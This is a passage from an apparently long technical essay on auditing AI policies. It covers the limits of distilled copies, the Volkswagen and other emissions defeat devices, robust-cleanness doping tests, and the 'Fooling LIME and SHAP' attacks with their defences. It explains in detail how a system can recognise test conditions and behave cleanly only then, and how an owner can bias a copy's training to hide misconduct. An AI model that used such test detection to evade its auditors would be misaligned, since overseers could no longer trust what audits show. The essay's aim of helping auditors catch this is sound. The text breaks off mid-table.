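If the distilled copy shows no misconduct and has 98.5% fidelity, the auditor can conclude only that the policy misbehaves in at most 1.5% of states, even ignoring sampling error. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require 99.9% fidelity.

The drone study by Farooq and Iqbal shows how hard that can be. They used 100,000 decisions for training and held out another 20,000, tried four limits on tree depth, and repeated their experiments with five random seeds.

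| Maximum tree depth | Fidelity | Disagreements per 20,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | 1,760 |
| 12 | 95.4% | 920 |
| 15 | 97.9% | 420 |
| 20 | 98.3% | 340 |

Increasing the tree's depth from 15 to 20 raised the number of leaves from about 1,800 to about 4,200 but raised fidelity by only 0.4 percentage points.

The training record averages 100 decisions per episode, so a drone that did one forbidden thing in every episode would do it in about 1% of its decisions. Even the deepest tree could omit that behaviour. At depth 15 a leaf holds about 56 training decisions on average, so an even rarer behaviour that occurs ten times in the whole record could be lost in a single leaf. If a behaviour occurs in fewer than about one in 6,700 decisions, there is at least a 5% chance that 20,000 independent held-out decisions don't include it.

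Farooq and Iqbal partly allowed for this when they translated the trees for verification. In their model, each leaf takes its main action with a probability measured on held-out data, 94% on average, and otherwise takes one of the other four actions at random. This preserves how often rare actions occur, but not which actions they are. If a network used all of the remaining 6% to move towards a neighbouring drone, the model would give that move a probability of only 1.5%. They don't claim that the model errs on the side of caution.

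### Reading the disagreements

If the copy never misbehaves, all of the policy's misconduct lies in the states where the two disagree. In the example with 10,000 test states, misconduct makes up 1% of all states but two thirds of the disagreements. An auditor who read ten of the 150 disagreements at random would have less than a one in 50,000 chance of seeing no misconduct. Reading only the disagreements reduces how much the auditor has to read, but not how many queries the auditor has to run. Misconduct that never occurred in the test states won't appear among the disagreements unless the auditor keeps comparing the copy and the policy in live use.

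The auditor can start by checking each disagreement against the known rules and setting aside those where only the copy breaks one. Those are flaws in the copy, like the paddle that missed the ball in toy Pong. The remaining disagreements are a mix of harmless differences, such as passing a shelf on the left or the right, and behaviour that the rules may not cover. In the drone study, 68% of the disagreements occurred in crowded airspace and 7% occurred close to a collision. That 7% is about 29 of the 420 held-out disagreements at depth 15, few enough to examine one by one.

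For longer lists, the auditor can train a second tree to predict where the disagreements occur. In *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) label each state "agree" or "disagree", fit a tree to the labels, and turn every branch that ends in "disagree" into a rule. They designed the method to compare a model with its retrained successor. In an example with artificial loan applications, it produced four rules, all about applicants with salaries above roughly 171,000.

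But the second tree can lose rare cases in the same way as the first. On electricity-price data, it found 84% of the disagreements caused by an abrupt shift in the data, but only 39% of those scattered by slight noise. Requiring each rule to cover at least 1% of the data cut the 39% to 25%. The auditor should therefore also read a random sample of the disagreements that no rule covers. A language model could help, since *VERBA* (2025) describes how to have one put the differences between two models' predictions into words.

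A disagreement also matters more if it leads to a bad outcome. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, run one policy in a simulator and query the other in every state. At each disagreement, they let the second policy take over for a few steps, then return to the branching point and continue with the first. They rank disagreements by the difference in value between the states the two policies reach, and drop near-duplicates. Then they swap the policies' roles, because the policy in control determines which states come up. An auditor could use the same procedure but rank disagreements by, for example, how close each branch brings the robot to a person.

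### Errors that make the policy look fairer

Some misconduct, such as bias, shows up only in totals over many decisions. The copy's mistakes can hide part of it even if they are spread evenly. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in another. In both groups, the copy repeats 90% of the approvals and turns 10% of the refusals into approvals. It then approves 58% and 42%, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proves that an imperfect copy of a biased model understates the bias when its error rates are equal in both groups, except in trivial cases.

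An owner who supplies the copy can hide much more. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) built simple copies that showed less than half of the original's unfairness, with fidelity above 81% on one dataset and above 90% on three others. To shrink the gap between groups, such a copy has to make different mistakes in each, such as extra approvals in one and extra refusals in the other. Shamsabadi and colleagues detect this by comparing the copy's error rates across groups. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that any imperfect copy will show some difference between groups. It is safer for the auditor to train the copy.

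### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

VIPER's remedy for lost behaviour is to give more weight to states where a mistake would be expensive. Let V(s) be the total reward the original policy expects from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the total if it first takes action a and then continues as usual. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all actions. This is the most that one wrong action there could cost. When VIPER redraws its training set, each state's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. If 1% of states have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5, the 1% make up about half of the new set, and the tree can no longer ignore them cheaply.

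Bastani and colleagues prove that counting errors without weighting them can favour the worse of two policies. In their example, the policy starts in the middle of a row of states, which we can take to extend nine states to either side. The best policy moves left eight times and then turns down through an exit worth 30 points. The left end is worth nothing, and the right end is worth slightly less than the exit, say 29.5. A policy that always goes left makes only one mistake, when it passes the exit, and scores zero. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the best policy in nine of its ten states but scores 29.5. Counting errors therefore favours the policy that scores zero. VIPER's weights are designed to limit the loss in expected reward, which is much smaller for the policy that always goes right.

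The weights also made the trees much smaller. In Atari Pong, a tree needed 769 nodes to get a perfect score with weighting and 7,967 with plain error counting. But the weighted trees are smaller because they ignore differences that hardly affect the score, and an auditor may care about some of those differences.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) instead uses the *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The training objective rewards the copy for choosing actions with a high advantage and penalises differences between its action probabilities and the original's. Unlike VIPER, this method works from a fixed record of the original's runs, provided the record includes the Q-values of all available actions. In a pole-balancing task where small errors quickly led to failure, the advantage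 term raised the average score and made it less variable. In a hill-climbing task where small errors mattered little, plain behaviour cloning was enough.

Dispoto and colleagues let the copy fall back on simpler behaviour where the choice of action makes little difference to reward. That is reasonable for explaining how a policy earns its reward, but misconduct may also have little effect on reward. If the warehouse robot's reward counts only deliveries, speeding past a person saves a few seconds, just as speeding down an empty aisle does, so neither method would give extra weight to the states near people. An auditor can fix this by weighting states by harm, for instance by counting every state within three metres of a person fifty times.

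### Weights that come from the audited policy

Choosing the weights independently also removes an opportunity for cheating. Both methods take their Q-values from the original policy, and Amitai and Amir note that such values are each agent's own estimates, not ground truth. A dishonest owner could presumably supply values that make the states with misconduct look unimportant. This is an inference from the methods' formulas, which use the values without checking them.

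The policy's own outputs might be enough to make misconduct rare in the redrawn training set. When a network has no Q-function, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability it gives each action. A state's weight is then the difference between the largest and smallest logarithms. If the robot's network gives its three actions probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, the weight is ln(98) ≈ 4.6. If the probabilities are 34%, 33% and 33%, the weight is only about 0.03. A designer could train the network to be almost undecided near people, with "drive fast" slightly ahead, and have the robot always take the most probable action. The robot would then speed every time, but each of those states would be about 150 times less likely to enter the training set than a state where the network gives one action 98%.

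The policy does not have to detect tests for this trick to work, because it behaves the same way in audited states and in use. The trick affects only the training of the copy, so if the auditor measures fidelity on held-out states without weights, the speeding still appears among the disagreements between the copy and the policy.

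## What did emissions defeat devices show about testing on a known cycle?

Car regulators have long audited engines on a fixed, public set of states, and carmakers have evaded these audits more than once. The best-known case became public on 18 September 2015, when the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests of its diesel cars. The policy here is the software of the engine controller, a small computer that uses readings such as speed, temperature and pedal position to control fuel injection and other engine functions. The misconduct is emitting more nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases, than the law allows.

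### The laboratory test

Technicians place the car on rollers so that its wheels can turn while it stays in place. A driver then follows a *test cycle*, which prescribes a speed for every second, while instruments measure the exhaust. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020) describes the cycle that Europe used at the time, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). It lasted 1,180 seconds and had four identical rounds of urban driving followed by a faster section. Before the test, the car had to cool for 6 to 36 hours at between 20 and 30°C.

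Regulators publish the details of emissions tests so that any laboratory can repeat a test and get a comparable result. The designer of an engine controller therefore knows the audited states in advance, almost second by second.

Carmakers had a reason to cheat because cutting emissions can cause other problems in the car. One way to reduce NOx is to feed some of the exhaust back into the engine, but this produces more soot, which clogs the car's soot filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, while the company had to meet a standard of 120,000 miles.

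### How the Volkswagen device worked

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) reconstructed the device from the controller's software and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. Bosch made the controller and, as far as the researchers could tell, wrote all of its code. Carmakers then adapted the software to each model by setting constants. One variable, which the documents call the "acoustic condition", was 1 in test mode and 0 in normal driving. The software set it as follows.

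1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. In one version, the temperatures had to be between −50 and 140°C, and the pressure had to be at least 795 hectopascals, which is typical of an altitude of about 2,000 metres. Almost every trip met these conditions and so began in test mode.
2. During the trip, the software compared the distance travelled with several pairs of curves. For each moment, a pair gave the shortest and longest distance the car could have covered if it were following a particular test cycle.
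3. If the distance fell outside a pair of curves, the software ruled out that pair for the rest of the trip.
4. Once it had ruled out every pair, it switched to normal driving.

The curves first appear in software from May 2007. Older versions relied on simpler limits, such as the time since the driver first pressed the accelerator, and these remained in use alongside the curves.

Other parts of the software used the variable to choose between two sets of constants, one for tests and one for the road. In documents from 2005, the variable affected at most two of the engine's subsystems. By 2009 it affected ten, including fuel injection and exhaust recirculation. Some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of NOx in normal driving.

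Volkswagen was still refining the device in December 2014, when California's regulators were already investigating the company's emissions. Passat software from that month had ten pairs of curves, three of which had an extra check on the steering wheel. A car on rollers drives straight ahead, so the software ruled out these three pairs if the wheel stayed more than 20° from its central position for over a second.

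To find out how common the device was, Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches firmware images (copies of the controller's software) for code that checks the distance travelled against two curves, then tests whether any known cycle fits between them. They ran it on 963 images and successfully analysed 924 (their introduction gives the total as 926). The program found a potential defeat device in 406 images, of which 333 had at least one active pair of curves. In 247 images, they confirmed that the variable changed the settings for exhaust recirculation.

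These figures come from software collected from Volkswagen's repair portal and enthusiasts' forums, so they don't show what share of cars on the road had the device. The program also can't find devices that work without curves. It could read the software itself, though, which an auditor who can only query a policy cannot do.

### Errors on the safe side

Most importantly, the device stayed in test mode until something ruled out a test. If it mistook a test for normal driving, the car would fail the test and the company might be caught, but the opposite mistake would only make the car run cleanly for a while. Its detector could therefore be crude, as long as it never missed a test.

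General Motors had used an even cruder detector in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Regulators tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the software treated air conditioning as proof that no test was under way. It then gave the engine a richer fuel mixture, which fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide above the limit. On cool days, when drivers left the air conditioning off, the car ran cleanly even though no test was under way, which did General Motors no harm. The company eventually paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

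Contag and colleagues also found what they consider a defeat device in the Fiat 500X, a diesel car whose NOx trap needs regular purging. The software purged the trap less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. This timer relies only on the NEDC being shorter than that. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test.

One-sided errors also make repeated testing useless. Extra queries help only if the detector sometimes mistakes a test for normal use, as the warehouse robot's did. A car whose detector never makes this mistake can pollute during much of its normal driving, within the limit set by the total variation bound, without polluting in any test. A thousand runs of the same cycle would all stay between the same curves, so the car would pass every time.

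### Would more test cycles have helped?

The Passat's software shows why regulators would have achieved little by adding more cycles to the test. One pair of curves was far enough apart for ten known test cycles to fit between them, including European, Californian and Japanese ones. Three of the ten were versions of the WLTP cycle, so the device covered the next European test years before Europe introduced it in 2017.

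Many ordinary trips would also have fitted between such widely spaced curves, and the car would have run cleanly on them. This is presumably why Volkswagen added the steering check to this pair. Most real trips soon include a turn too sharp to occur in a test on rollers.

Additional cycles help somewhat if they force the designer to keep emissions low in a wider range of normal driving. But the designer can still make the car recognize a test by any cue that all the cycles share, such as a steering wheel that hardly moves. Similarly, rearranging the shelves in the test hall for each audit makes little difference if the warehouse robot can recognize an audit by the yellow vests the volunteers always wear.

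### Measuring on the road

Tests on ordinary roads produced the evidence that exposed Volkswagen. In a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, engineers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on the US West Coast. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of NOx, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the standard on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit on the road too, which suggests that it was technically possible for a diesel car to run cleanly there.

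The engineers didn't need to know how the device worked, or even that it existed. They measured the cars in states that the software was unlikely to treat as a test. But their results showed only a gap, and for more than a year Volkswagen attributed it to technical problems and unusual driving conditions. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," Kirill Levchenko, who worked on the firmware study, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017), referring to tests on rollers.

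Europe has since replaced the NEDC with the WLTP cycle and added the Real Driving Emissions test on public roads. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) point out that the new laboratory test is still a single scenario. The road test is a bigger change, because the route, traffic and weather differ each time. It also has a looser NOx limit of 168 milligrams per kilometre for cars approved in 2020 or earlier and 120 for later ones, compared with 80 in the laboratory.

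The road test also has limits. Under Europe's original rules, a trip counts only if the temperature is between −7 and 35°C, the altitude is at most 1,300 metres, the driving is not too aggressive, and the trip includes set shares of urban, rural and motorway driving. The test therefore does not measure a car's emissions on colder days or higher mountain roads.

These boundaries could also serve as cues. Biewer and colleagues used a phone app, LolaDrives, to run their own road tests using data from the car's diagnostic port. The engine controller has the same data, so it could in principle calculate whether a trip might still count as a valid test, and run the engine cleanly until that was ruled out. This would be the same one-sided logic as Volkswagen's, but the car would have to stay clean in far more of its normal driving. The measuring equipment might be a cue too, since the portable kit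 in the 2020 study also plugs into the diagnostic port.

### Temperature windows in court

Some cars reduce their emissions controls outside a certain range of temperatures, called a *temperature window*. This can make them run cleaner in a test than on the road without the software recognising the test cycle. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on software that Volkswagen had installed to replace its original defeat device. The new software cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33°C. That range includes every temperature the NEDC rules allowed, but temperatures in Europe fall outside it for much of the year. The court held that the new software was also a defeat device. Carmakers can justify a defeat device only if it is strictly necessary to protect the engine from immediate damage that would make driving dangerous, and they cannot justify one that would operate for most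 of the year.

A measured gap between emissions in the laboratory and on the road doesn't prove that a mechanism is unlawful, because the mechanism may fall under the exception for protecting the engine. But the Court of Justice ruled in August 2025 that a carmaker can't escape liability just because the authorities approved the device.

In July 2026 the High Court in London rejected most of the main accusations against Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan but found some faults. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* reports that the trial examined 20 sample cars and is part of a set of group actions with about 1.6 million claimants. All five carmakers denied designing their systems to evade tests. In October the court refused the claimants permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits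 Against Carmakers*, 2026). Their lawyers plan to ask the Court of Appeal directly (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026).

### Robust cleanness

A road test compares a car with a legal limit. An auditor can also compare the car with itself, by changing the standard test slightly and checking whether the result changes a lot. D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, turned this idea into a formal property called *robust cleanness*. Let i be an input from the standard test, i′ any other input, and P(i) and P(i′) the program's outputs. The program is robustly clean if

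d_in(i, i′) ≤ κ_in implies d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ κ_out,

where d_in and d_out measure the distance between two inputs and between two outputs. The constants κ_in and κ_out specify how far the inputs may differ and how much the outputs may then differ.

Their toy example is a controller that injects a cleaning fluid into the exhaust. The standard test covers throttle settings up to 1, but the throttle goes up to 2. At setting x, an honest program injects x² units of fluid and the car emits x³/(2x²) = x/2 units of NOx. A cheating program does the same up to setting 1 but injects only x units above it, so the car then emits x²/2 units. Let κ_in be 2 and κ_out be 1. Between settings 1 and 2, emissions rise from 0.5 to 1 with the honest program, which is acceptable, but from 0.5 to 2 with the cheating program, which is more than κ_out allows.

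The warehouse robot's auditor could dress the volunteers in grey and keep everything else in the test hall the same. If the robot then drove fast near them, a small change in the input would have caused a large change in behaviour.

Robust cleanness doesn't cover everything an auditor might care about. A car that is equally dirty everywhere meets the definition, and so does a car that turns dirty only far from the standard cycle. If the permitted distance is public, a designer can also widen the detector's curves to include every permitted variation. The test is still useful in that case, because the car has to run cleanly in more of its normal driving.

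### The Nissan experiment

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried the idea on a Nissan NV200 with a Renault diesel engine. They allowed the speed to differ from the standard run by up to 15 km/h at any moment, and the NOx by up to 180 mg/km. They altered the NEDC in two ways. One version raised the acceleration from 0.94 to 1.5 m/s² at four points. The other added 5·sin(0.5t) km/h to the speed at second t, so that the car sped up and slowed down about every 13 seconds.

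| Cycle | NOx (mg/km) | Difference from standard cycle | CO₂ (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard NEDC | 180 | – | 189 |
| Harder acceleration | 204 | 24 | 186 |
| Added sine wave | 584 | 404 | 182 |

The harder acceleration made little difference, but the sine wave more than tripled the NOx and took the car far beyond the allowed deviation.

Frequent changes of speed may also raise NOx in a car without a defeat device, so there could be a physical explanation. But the sine wave by itself never requires an acceleration above 0.7 m/s², and the much harder accelerations in the other version made little difference. The car also emitted slightly less CO₂, so burning more fuel can't explain the extra NOx. Still, constant changes of speed might disturb exhaust recirculation in a way that a few hard accelerations don't.

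The standard test result was also suspicious, because the measured 180 mg/km was about three times the 60.8 mg/km given in the car's documents. Biewer and colleagues thought the likely causes were a lack of calibration and of the optimisations a manufacturer would make for an official test.

### The repeat in 2020

In a 2020 study, Biewer and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model of car and followed the NEDC's rules on preparation and temperature. Two standard runs averaged 182 mg/km, so the high baseline was not due to poor preparation. With the same allowance of 180 mg/km, any result above 362 mg/km counted as a failure. The researchers drove each altered cycle twice.

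| Altered cycle | NOx in run 1 (mg/km) | NOx in run 2 (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the urban section reordered | 392 | 316 |
| NEDC twice in a row: first half | 229 | 207 |
| NEDC twice in a row: second half | 382 | 408 |
| Added sine wave | 483 | 632 |

Some of these runs didn't count at first because the driver strayed too far from the intended speeds. In one sine-wave run, the speed differed from the standard run by up to 18 km/h, but much of the difference came from speeding up or braking slightly too early or late. The researchers therefore compared each speed with the closest speed in the other run within two seconds of the same moment. This reduced the largest difference to 15 km/h, so the run counted, and the car failed. With tolerances of two or three seconds, only the second reordered run passed.

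The double-cycle result is the hardest to explain physically. Many methods of cleaning exhaust need a hot engine and none needs a cold one, so emissions should have been lower on the second cycle, but they nearly doubled. Biewer and colleagues see no physical explanation and note that a timer set to the length of the NEDC could easily produce this result.

In the reordered cycle, the extra NOx appeared mainly in the final fast section, which the researchers had left unchanged. The car drove that section at the same speeds as before, but after a different sequence of driving. One would expect this result from a controller whose behaviour depends on whether the trip so far has looked like a test. The researchers accept that physics might explain part of the increase with the sine wave, but consider factors of 2.7 and 3.5 too large for a trustworthy system.

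The results give strong grounds for suspicion, but they don't prove that anyone designed the car to cheat. Exhaust systems can have internal cleaning phases that start at times an outsider can't predict, and two runs per cycle are too few to average these out. The researchers also chose the thresholds themselves, though an allowance that lets NOx almost double is generous to the carmaker.

### Choosing which neighbours to test

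A car can pass one of these variations and still have a defeat device. The sine wave, for example, barely affects the distance travelled. In the 2019 test, the Nissan covered 11,171 metres with it and 11,029 without it. Volkswagen's device compared distance with time, so it would probably have stayed in test mode, and the car would have passed. Driving 10 km/h above the standard speed throughout, which the experiment's rules also permit, would have put the car over three kilometres ahead by the end and made it much more likely to leave the device's distance-time curves. An auditor who doesn't know which cue a detector uses needs to try many kinds of variation.

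This is slow and expensive with real cars, so Biewer and colleagues (2023) search for promising variations on a computer. They record a car's speed, acceleration and NOx emissions every second on ordinary trips, and predict the emissions at any moment by averaging the recorded values at similar speeds and accelerations. This predictor is a very simple distilled copy of the car. An algorithm tries up to 3,000 cycles within 15 km/h of the NEDC and picks the one with the worst predicted result, which the auditor can then drive on rollers.

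The copy predicted that a 2020 Audi A6 would emit 86 mg/km on the NEDC and 182 mg/km on the worst variation. The difference of 96 exceeded the researchers' limit of 88. For the car's 2021 successor, the copy predicted only 9 and 11 mg/km. The researchers left the actual driving tests for later, so the first car's failure is only a prediction.

The copy was trained on road trips and uses only speed and acceleration, so it also can't represent a car that runs more cleanly because the steering wheel is straight or a timer hasn't run out. For a car like Volkswagen's, it would predict the high emissions of normal driving even on the standard cycle. The auditor could still use this prediction by driving the standard cycle on rollers, because measured emissions far below it would be a sign of a defeat device.

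## What did the attacks on LIME and SHAP show about artificial test inputs?

LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools for explaining a machine-learning model's decisions, both test the model on invented inputs. Inputs that resemble no real case can be recognised as a test, and the owner of a biased model can exploit this to make it look fair.

### How LIME and SHAP explain one decision

LIME and SHAP distil a model only around a single case, such as one loan applicant, whereas an auditor wants a distilled tree to cover every state. The tools create many altered versions of the case, query the model on each, and fit a linear model to the answers. The linear model multiplies each input, or *feature*, by a weight and adds up the results. The weights serve as the explanation, so a large weight on gender suggests that the applicant's gender mattered to the decision.

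Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe both tools with one formula. If f is the model and x the case, the tool looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the altered cases x′, π(x′) determines how much each one counts, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. LIME alters a case by adding random noise to every feature, and gives more weight to altered cases that stay close to the original.

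SHAP keeps some of a case's features and replaces the others with values from a set of background cases. It sets π so that the weights of g approximate *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. To calculate them, one starts from the background values and restores the case's real values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's average output when that feature is restored, averaged over all possible orders. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the background cases.

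Suppose a model gives a defendant the rating 1, for high risk, only because the defendant is Black, and its average rating across the background data is 0.5. Restoring the defendant's race always raises the average from 0.5 to 1, and restoring any other feature changes nothing. SHAP therefore gives race a value of 0.5 and every other feature zero, which is a correct explanation.

### The two-part model

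Adding noise or mixing values from different people tends to produce unrealistic cases. When Slack and colleagues plotted real defendants and LIME's altered versions of them in two dimensions, the two groups looked clearly different. This suggested a model in two parts:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is a biased rule and ψ is an innocuous one. An ordinary classifier serves as the test detector, and its output determines which rule is used. The system applies the biased rule to real people and the innocuous one to most of the explanation tool's queries.

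Slack and colleagues tried this on three datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in a Florida county and their predicted risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities, half of which have a high rate of violent crime. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The biased rule used only gender in German Credit and only race in the other two datasets. The innocuous rule used a decoy. In German Credit, the decoy was an existing feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. In the other two, it was one or two random features unrelated to race.

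The table gives the share of held-out cases in which the attack moved the sensitive feature out of first place in the explanation. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased rule on real cases.

| Dataset | LIME misled, one decoy | SHAP misled, one decoy | SHAP misled, two decoys | Agreement with the biased rule (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
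| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME agreed with the biased rule on every real case in all three datasets. For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack and 0.0 after it, while the decoy's weight rose from 0.0 to 0.42. In a 2021 follow-up (*Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues again misled LIME in every COMPAS case, with either one or two decoys.

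SHAP was harder to fool with two decoys because its values must add up to a fixed total. When no single feature explains the answers, SHAP divides the credit among several. Each decoy then gets only part of the credit, so race can rank first with a smaller share.

Fooling SHAP also had a drawback for the owner. On COMPAS, the model departed from the biased rule for 9% of real defendants. An innocuous rule based on a random decoy agrees with the biased rule about half the time, so the detector must have misclassified roughly 18% of real defendants as test queries, and the model applied the innocuous rule to them. An owner who wants to discriminate loses the chance to do so with each such mistake, just as Volkswagen lost the benefit of cheating whenever a car ran cleanly on an ordinary trip.

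### How accurate the detector had to be

Slack and colleagues also varied the quality of the detector on COMPAS, measured by its F1 score. This score combines the share of flagged cases that were altered with the share of altered cases that the detector flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1. LIME mostly kept identifying race as the main feature until the score approached 0.8, and then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate detector could completely hide the role of race in its explanations.

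Balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on real cases and on altered ones, translates directly into a lower bound on total variation distance. An F1 score doesn't, because it depends on the mix of real and altered cases. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) rebuilt the attack and measured a balanced accuracy of 99% for LIME on all three datasets. The distance between LIME's queries and real cases must therefore be at least about 0.98, so the total variation bound allows almost any amount of hidden bias. For SHAP, the balanced accuracy was 71% to 85%, which implies a distance of at least 0.42 to 0.70.

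Models with detectors built for LIME didn't fool SHAP, and models with detectors built for SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An auditor can therefore gain something by using a tool the owner didn't expect. Changing the settings of the expected tool achieved little. The attack on LIME worked equally well with a wide range of weightings, and the attack on SHAP worked equally well with 5, 10 or 15 groups of background cases.

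### Honest models outside their range

Artificial inputs can also produce a wrong explanation of a model that nobody designed to mislead auditors. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) gives the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits. SHAP's usual method splices together pixels from different images. The network has never trained on images like these, so its outputs on them may be erratic.

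*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) directly tests this weakness. The test models agreed with an original model wherever data were common and differed from it only where data were rare, but their Shapley values differed drastically from the original's when calculated in the usual way. So a strange explanation doesn't prove that a model is cheating, and an auditor can't tell from an innocent-looking explanation alone whether the model is fair, has a test detector, or merely behaves oddly on spliced inputs.

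### Drawing more realistic inputs

One remedy is to make the altered cases realistic. In *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) give the example of a dataset of houses. If SHAP keeps a house's size and replaces its price with one from another house, it creates many huge houses at tiny prices, which a detector can easily recognise. They replaced these alterations with cases from a *data generator*, a model that learns which values occur together and uses those patterns to draw new cases. Of the three generators they tried, one based on random decision trees worked best.

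They also made the test much more convincing by assuming that an attacker would find out about the change and giving the attacker the same generators. With another of the three generators, based on a type of neural network, LIME identified race in every COMPAS case when the attacker had prepared for ordinary LIME, but in none when the attacker had the same generator.

The table shows how often each tool ranked the sensitive feature first when the attacker used one decoy and had prepared for that exact version of the tool.

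| Dataset | Ordinary LIME | LIME with tree generator | Ordinary SHAP | SHAP with tree generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0% | 100% | 43% | 20% |
| German Credit | 0% | 92% | 10% | 0% |
| Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

The tree generator protected LIME on two datasets but didn't help SHAP against a prepared attacker. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that this is because the tools use the generated cases differently. LIME queries the model on complete generated cases. SHAP combines some of their values with values from the original case, which can bring back the unrealistic combinations.

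A third tool, IME, was fairly robust without modification. It also computes Shapley values, but it averages over many samples instead of fitting a linear model, which makes it slower. Against an attacker who had prepared for it, IME ranked the sensitive feature first in 77% of cases on COMPAS and 67% on German Credit, but only 8% on Communities and Crime.

The failure on Communities and Crime probably happened because many of the dataset's 100 features depend on each other, such as the shares of different ethnic groups in the population. A generator that draws these shares with even slight errors produces communities whose shares don't add up properly. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think the generators missed such constraints while the detector learned them. LIME with the tree generator failed on this dataset even when the attacker had prepared for a different generator, so the generated communities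 must have been easy to recognise.

### What the attacker lost, and what LIME still missed

Realistic queries also made the attacker's model less biased in use. On COMPAS, a model prepared for ordinary LIME applied the biased rule to 98% of real defendants. A model prepared for the tree generator applied it to only 54%, because its detector misclassified so many real defendants as queries.

The attacker can choose how certain the detector must be that a case is real before the biased rule applies. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja varied this threshold in separate runs, again with one decoy and with the tree generator on both sides. At a threshold of 40%, the model applied the biased rule to 75% of real defendants, and LIME ranked race first every time. At 50%, the model applied the rule to 54% of real defendants, and LIME ranked race first for 75% of all defendants. At 60%, the model still applied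 the rule to 28% of real defendants, but LIME never ranked race first.

The last result weakens the case for realistic sampling as a complete defence. A model that judges more than a quarter of defendants purely by race is unacceptable. LIME may have missed this because the decoy decided most of the answers, so a single linear fit gave it the largest weight. That would be approximation error as well as evasion. The auditor should at least look at the whole explanation, and preferably at the model's answers. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja are more optimistic, because IME and SHAP with the tree generator still detected race in some cases at the stricter thresholds, and they argue that a few such cases would be enough to alert an auditor.

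Realistic sampling has other drawbacks. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) estimate that one accurate way of averaging over realistic cases takes 10 to 100 times as many queries as the usual method. Realistic sampling can also assign importance to a feature the model ignores, if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. They also show that these explanations can still be manipulated by changing the model in regions where data are rare. Their own version of Shapley values accounts for the density of the data, so such changes have little effect on the explanation.

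Carmichael and Scheirer discuss CLIME, a variant of LIME that resists the attack by constraining the queries. It works only with discrete data, and an expert in the field has to write the constraints. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists several more defences, including one that replaces the features SHAP removes with *knockoffs*, artificial features that imitate the statistical relationships among the real ones.

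### Detecting the switch

An auditor can also keep the unrealistic queries and use them to catch the model switching. Carmichael and Scheirer start from a collection of real cases and the model's answers to them. For any further case, they find the 15 most similar real cases and check whether the model's answer fits theirs. If d_same is the distance to the neighbours with the same answer and d_other the distance to those with a different one, the case gets a score of

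d_other / (d_same + d_other).

An answer scores 1 if all the neighbours share it and 0 if none do. A model that uses race to classify real defendants and a random decoy to classify altered ones will often give altered cases different answers from those of their real neighbours. The auditor's test statistic is therefore, roughly, the average score of the real cases minus that of the altered ones.

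| Tool | Statistic without an attack | Statistic with an attack |
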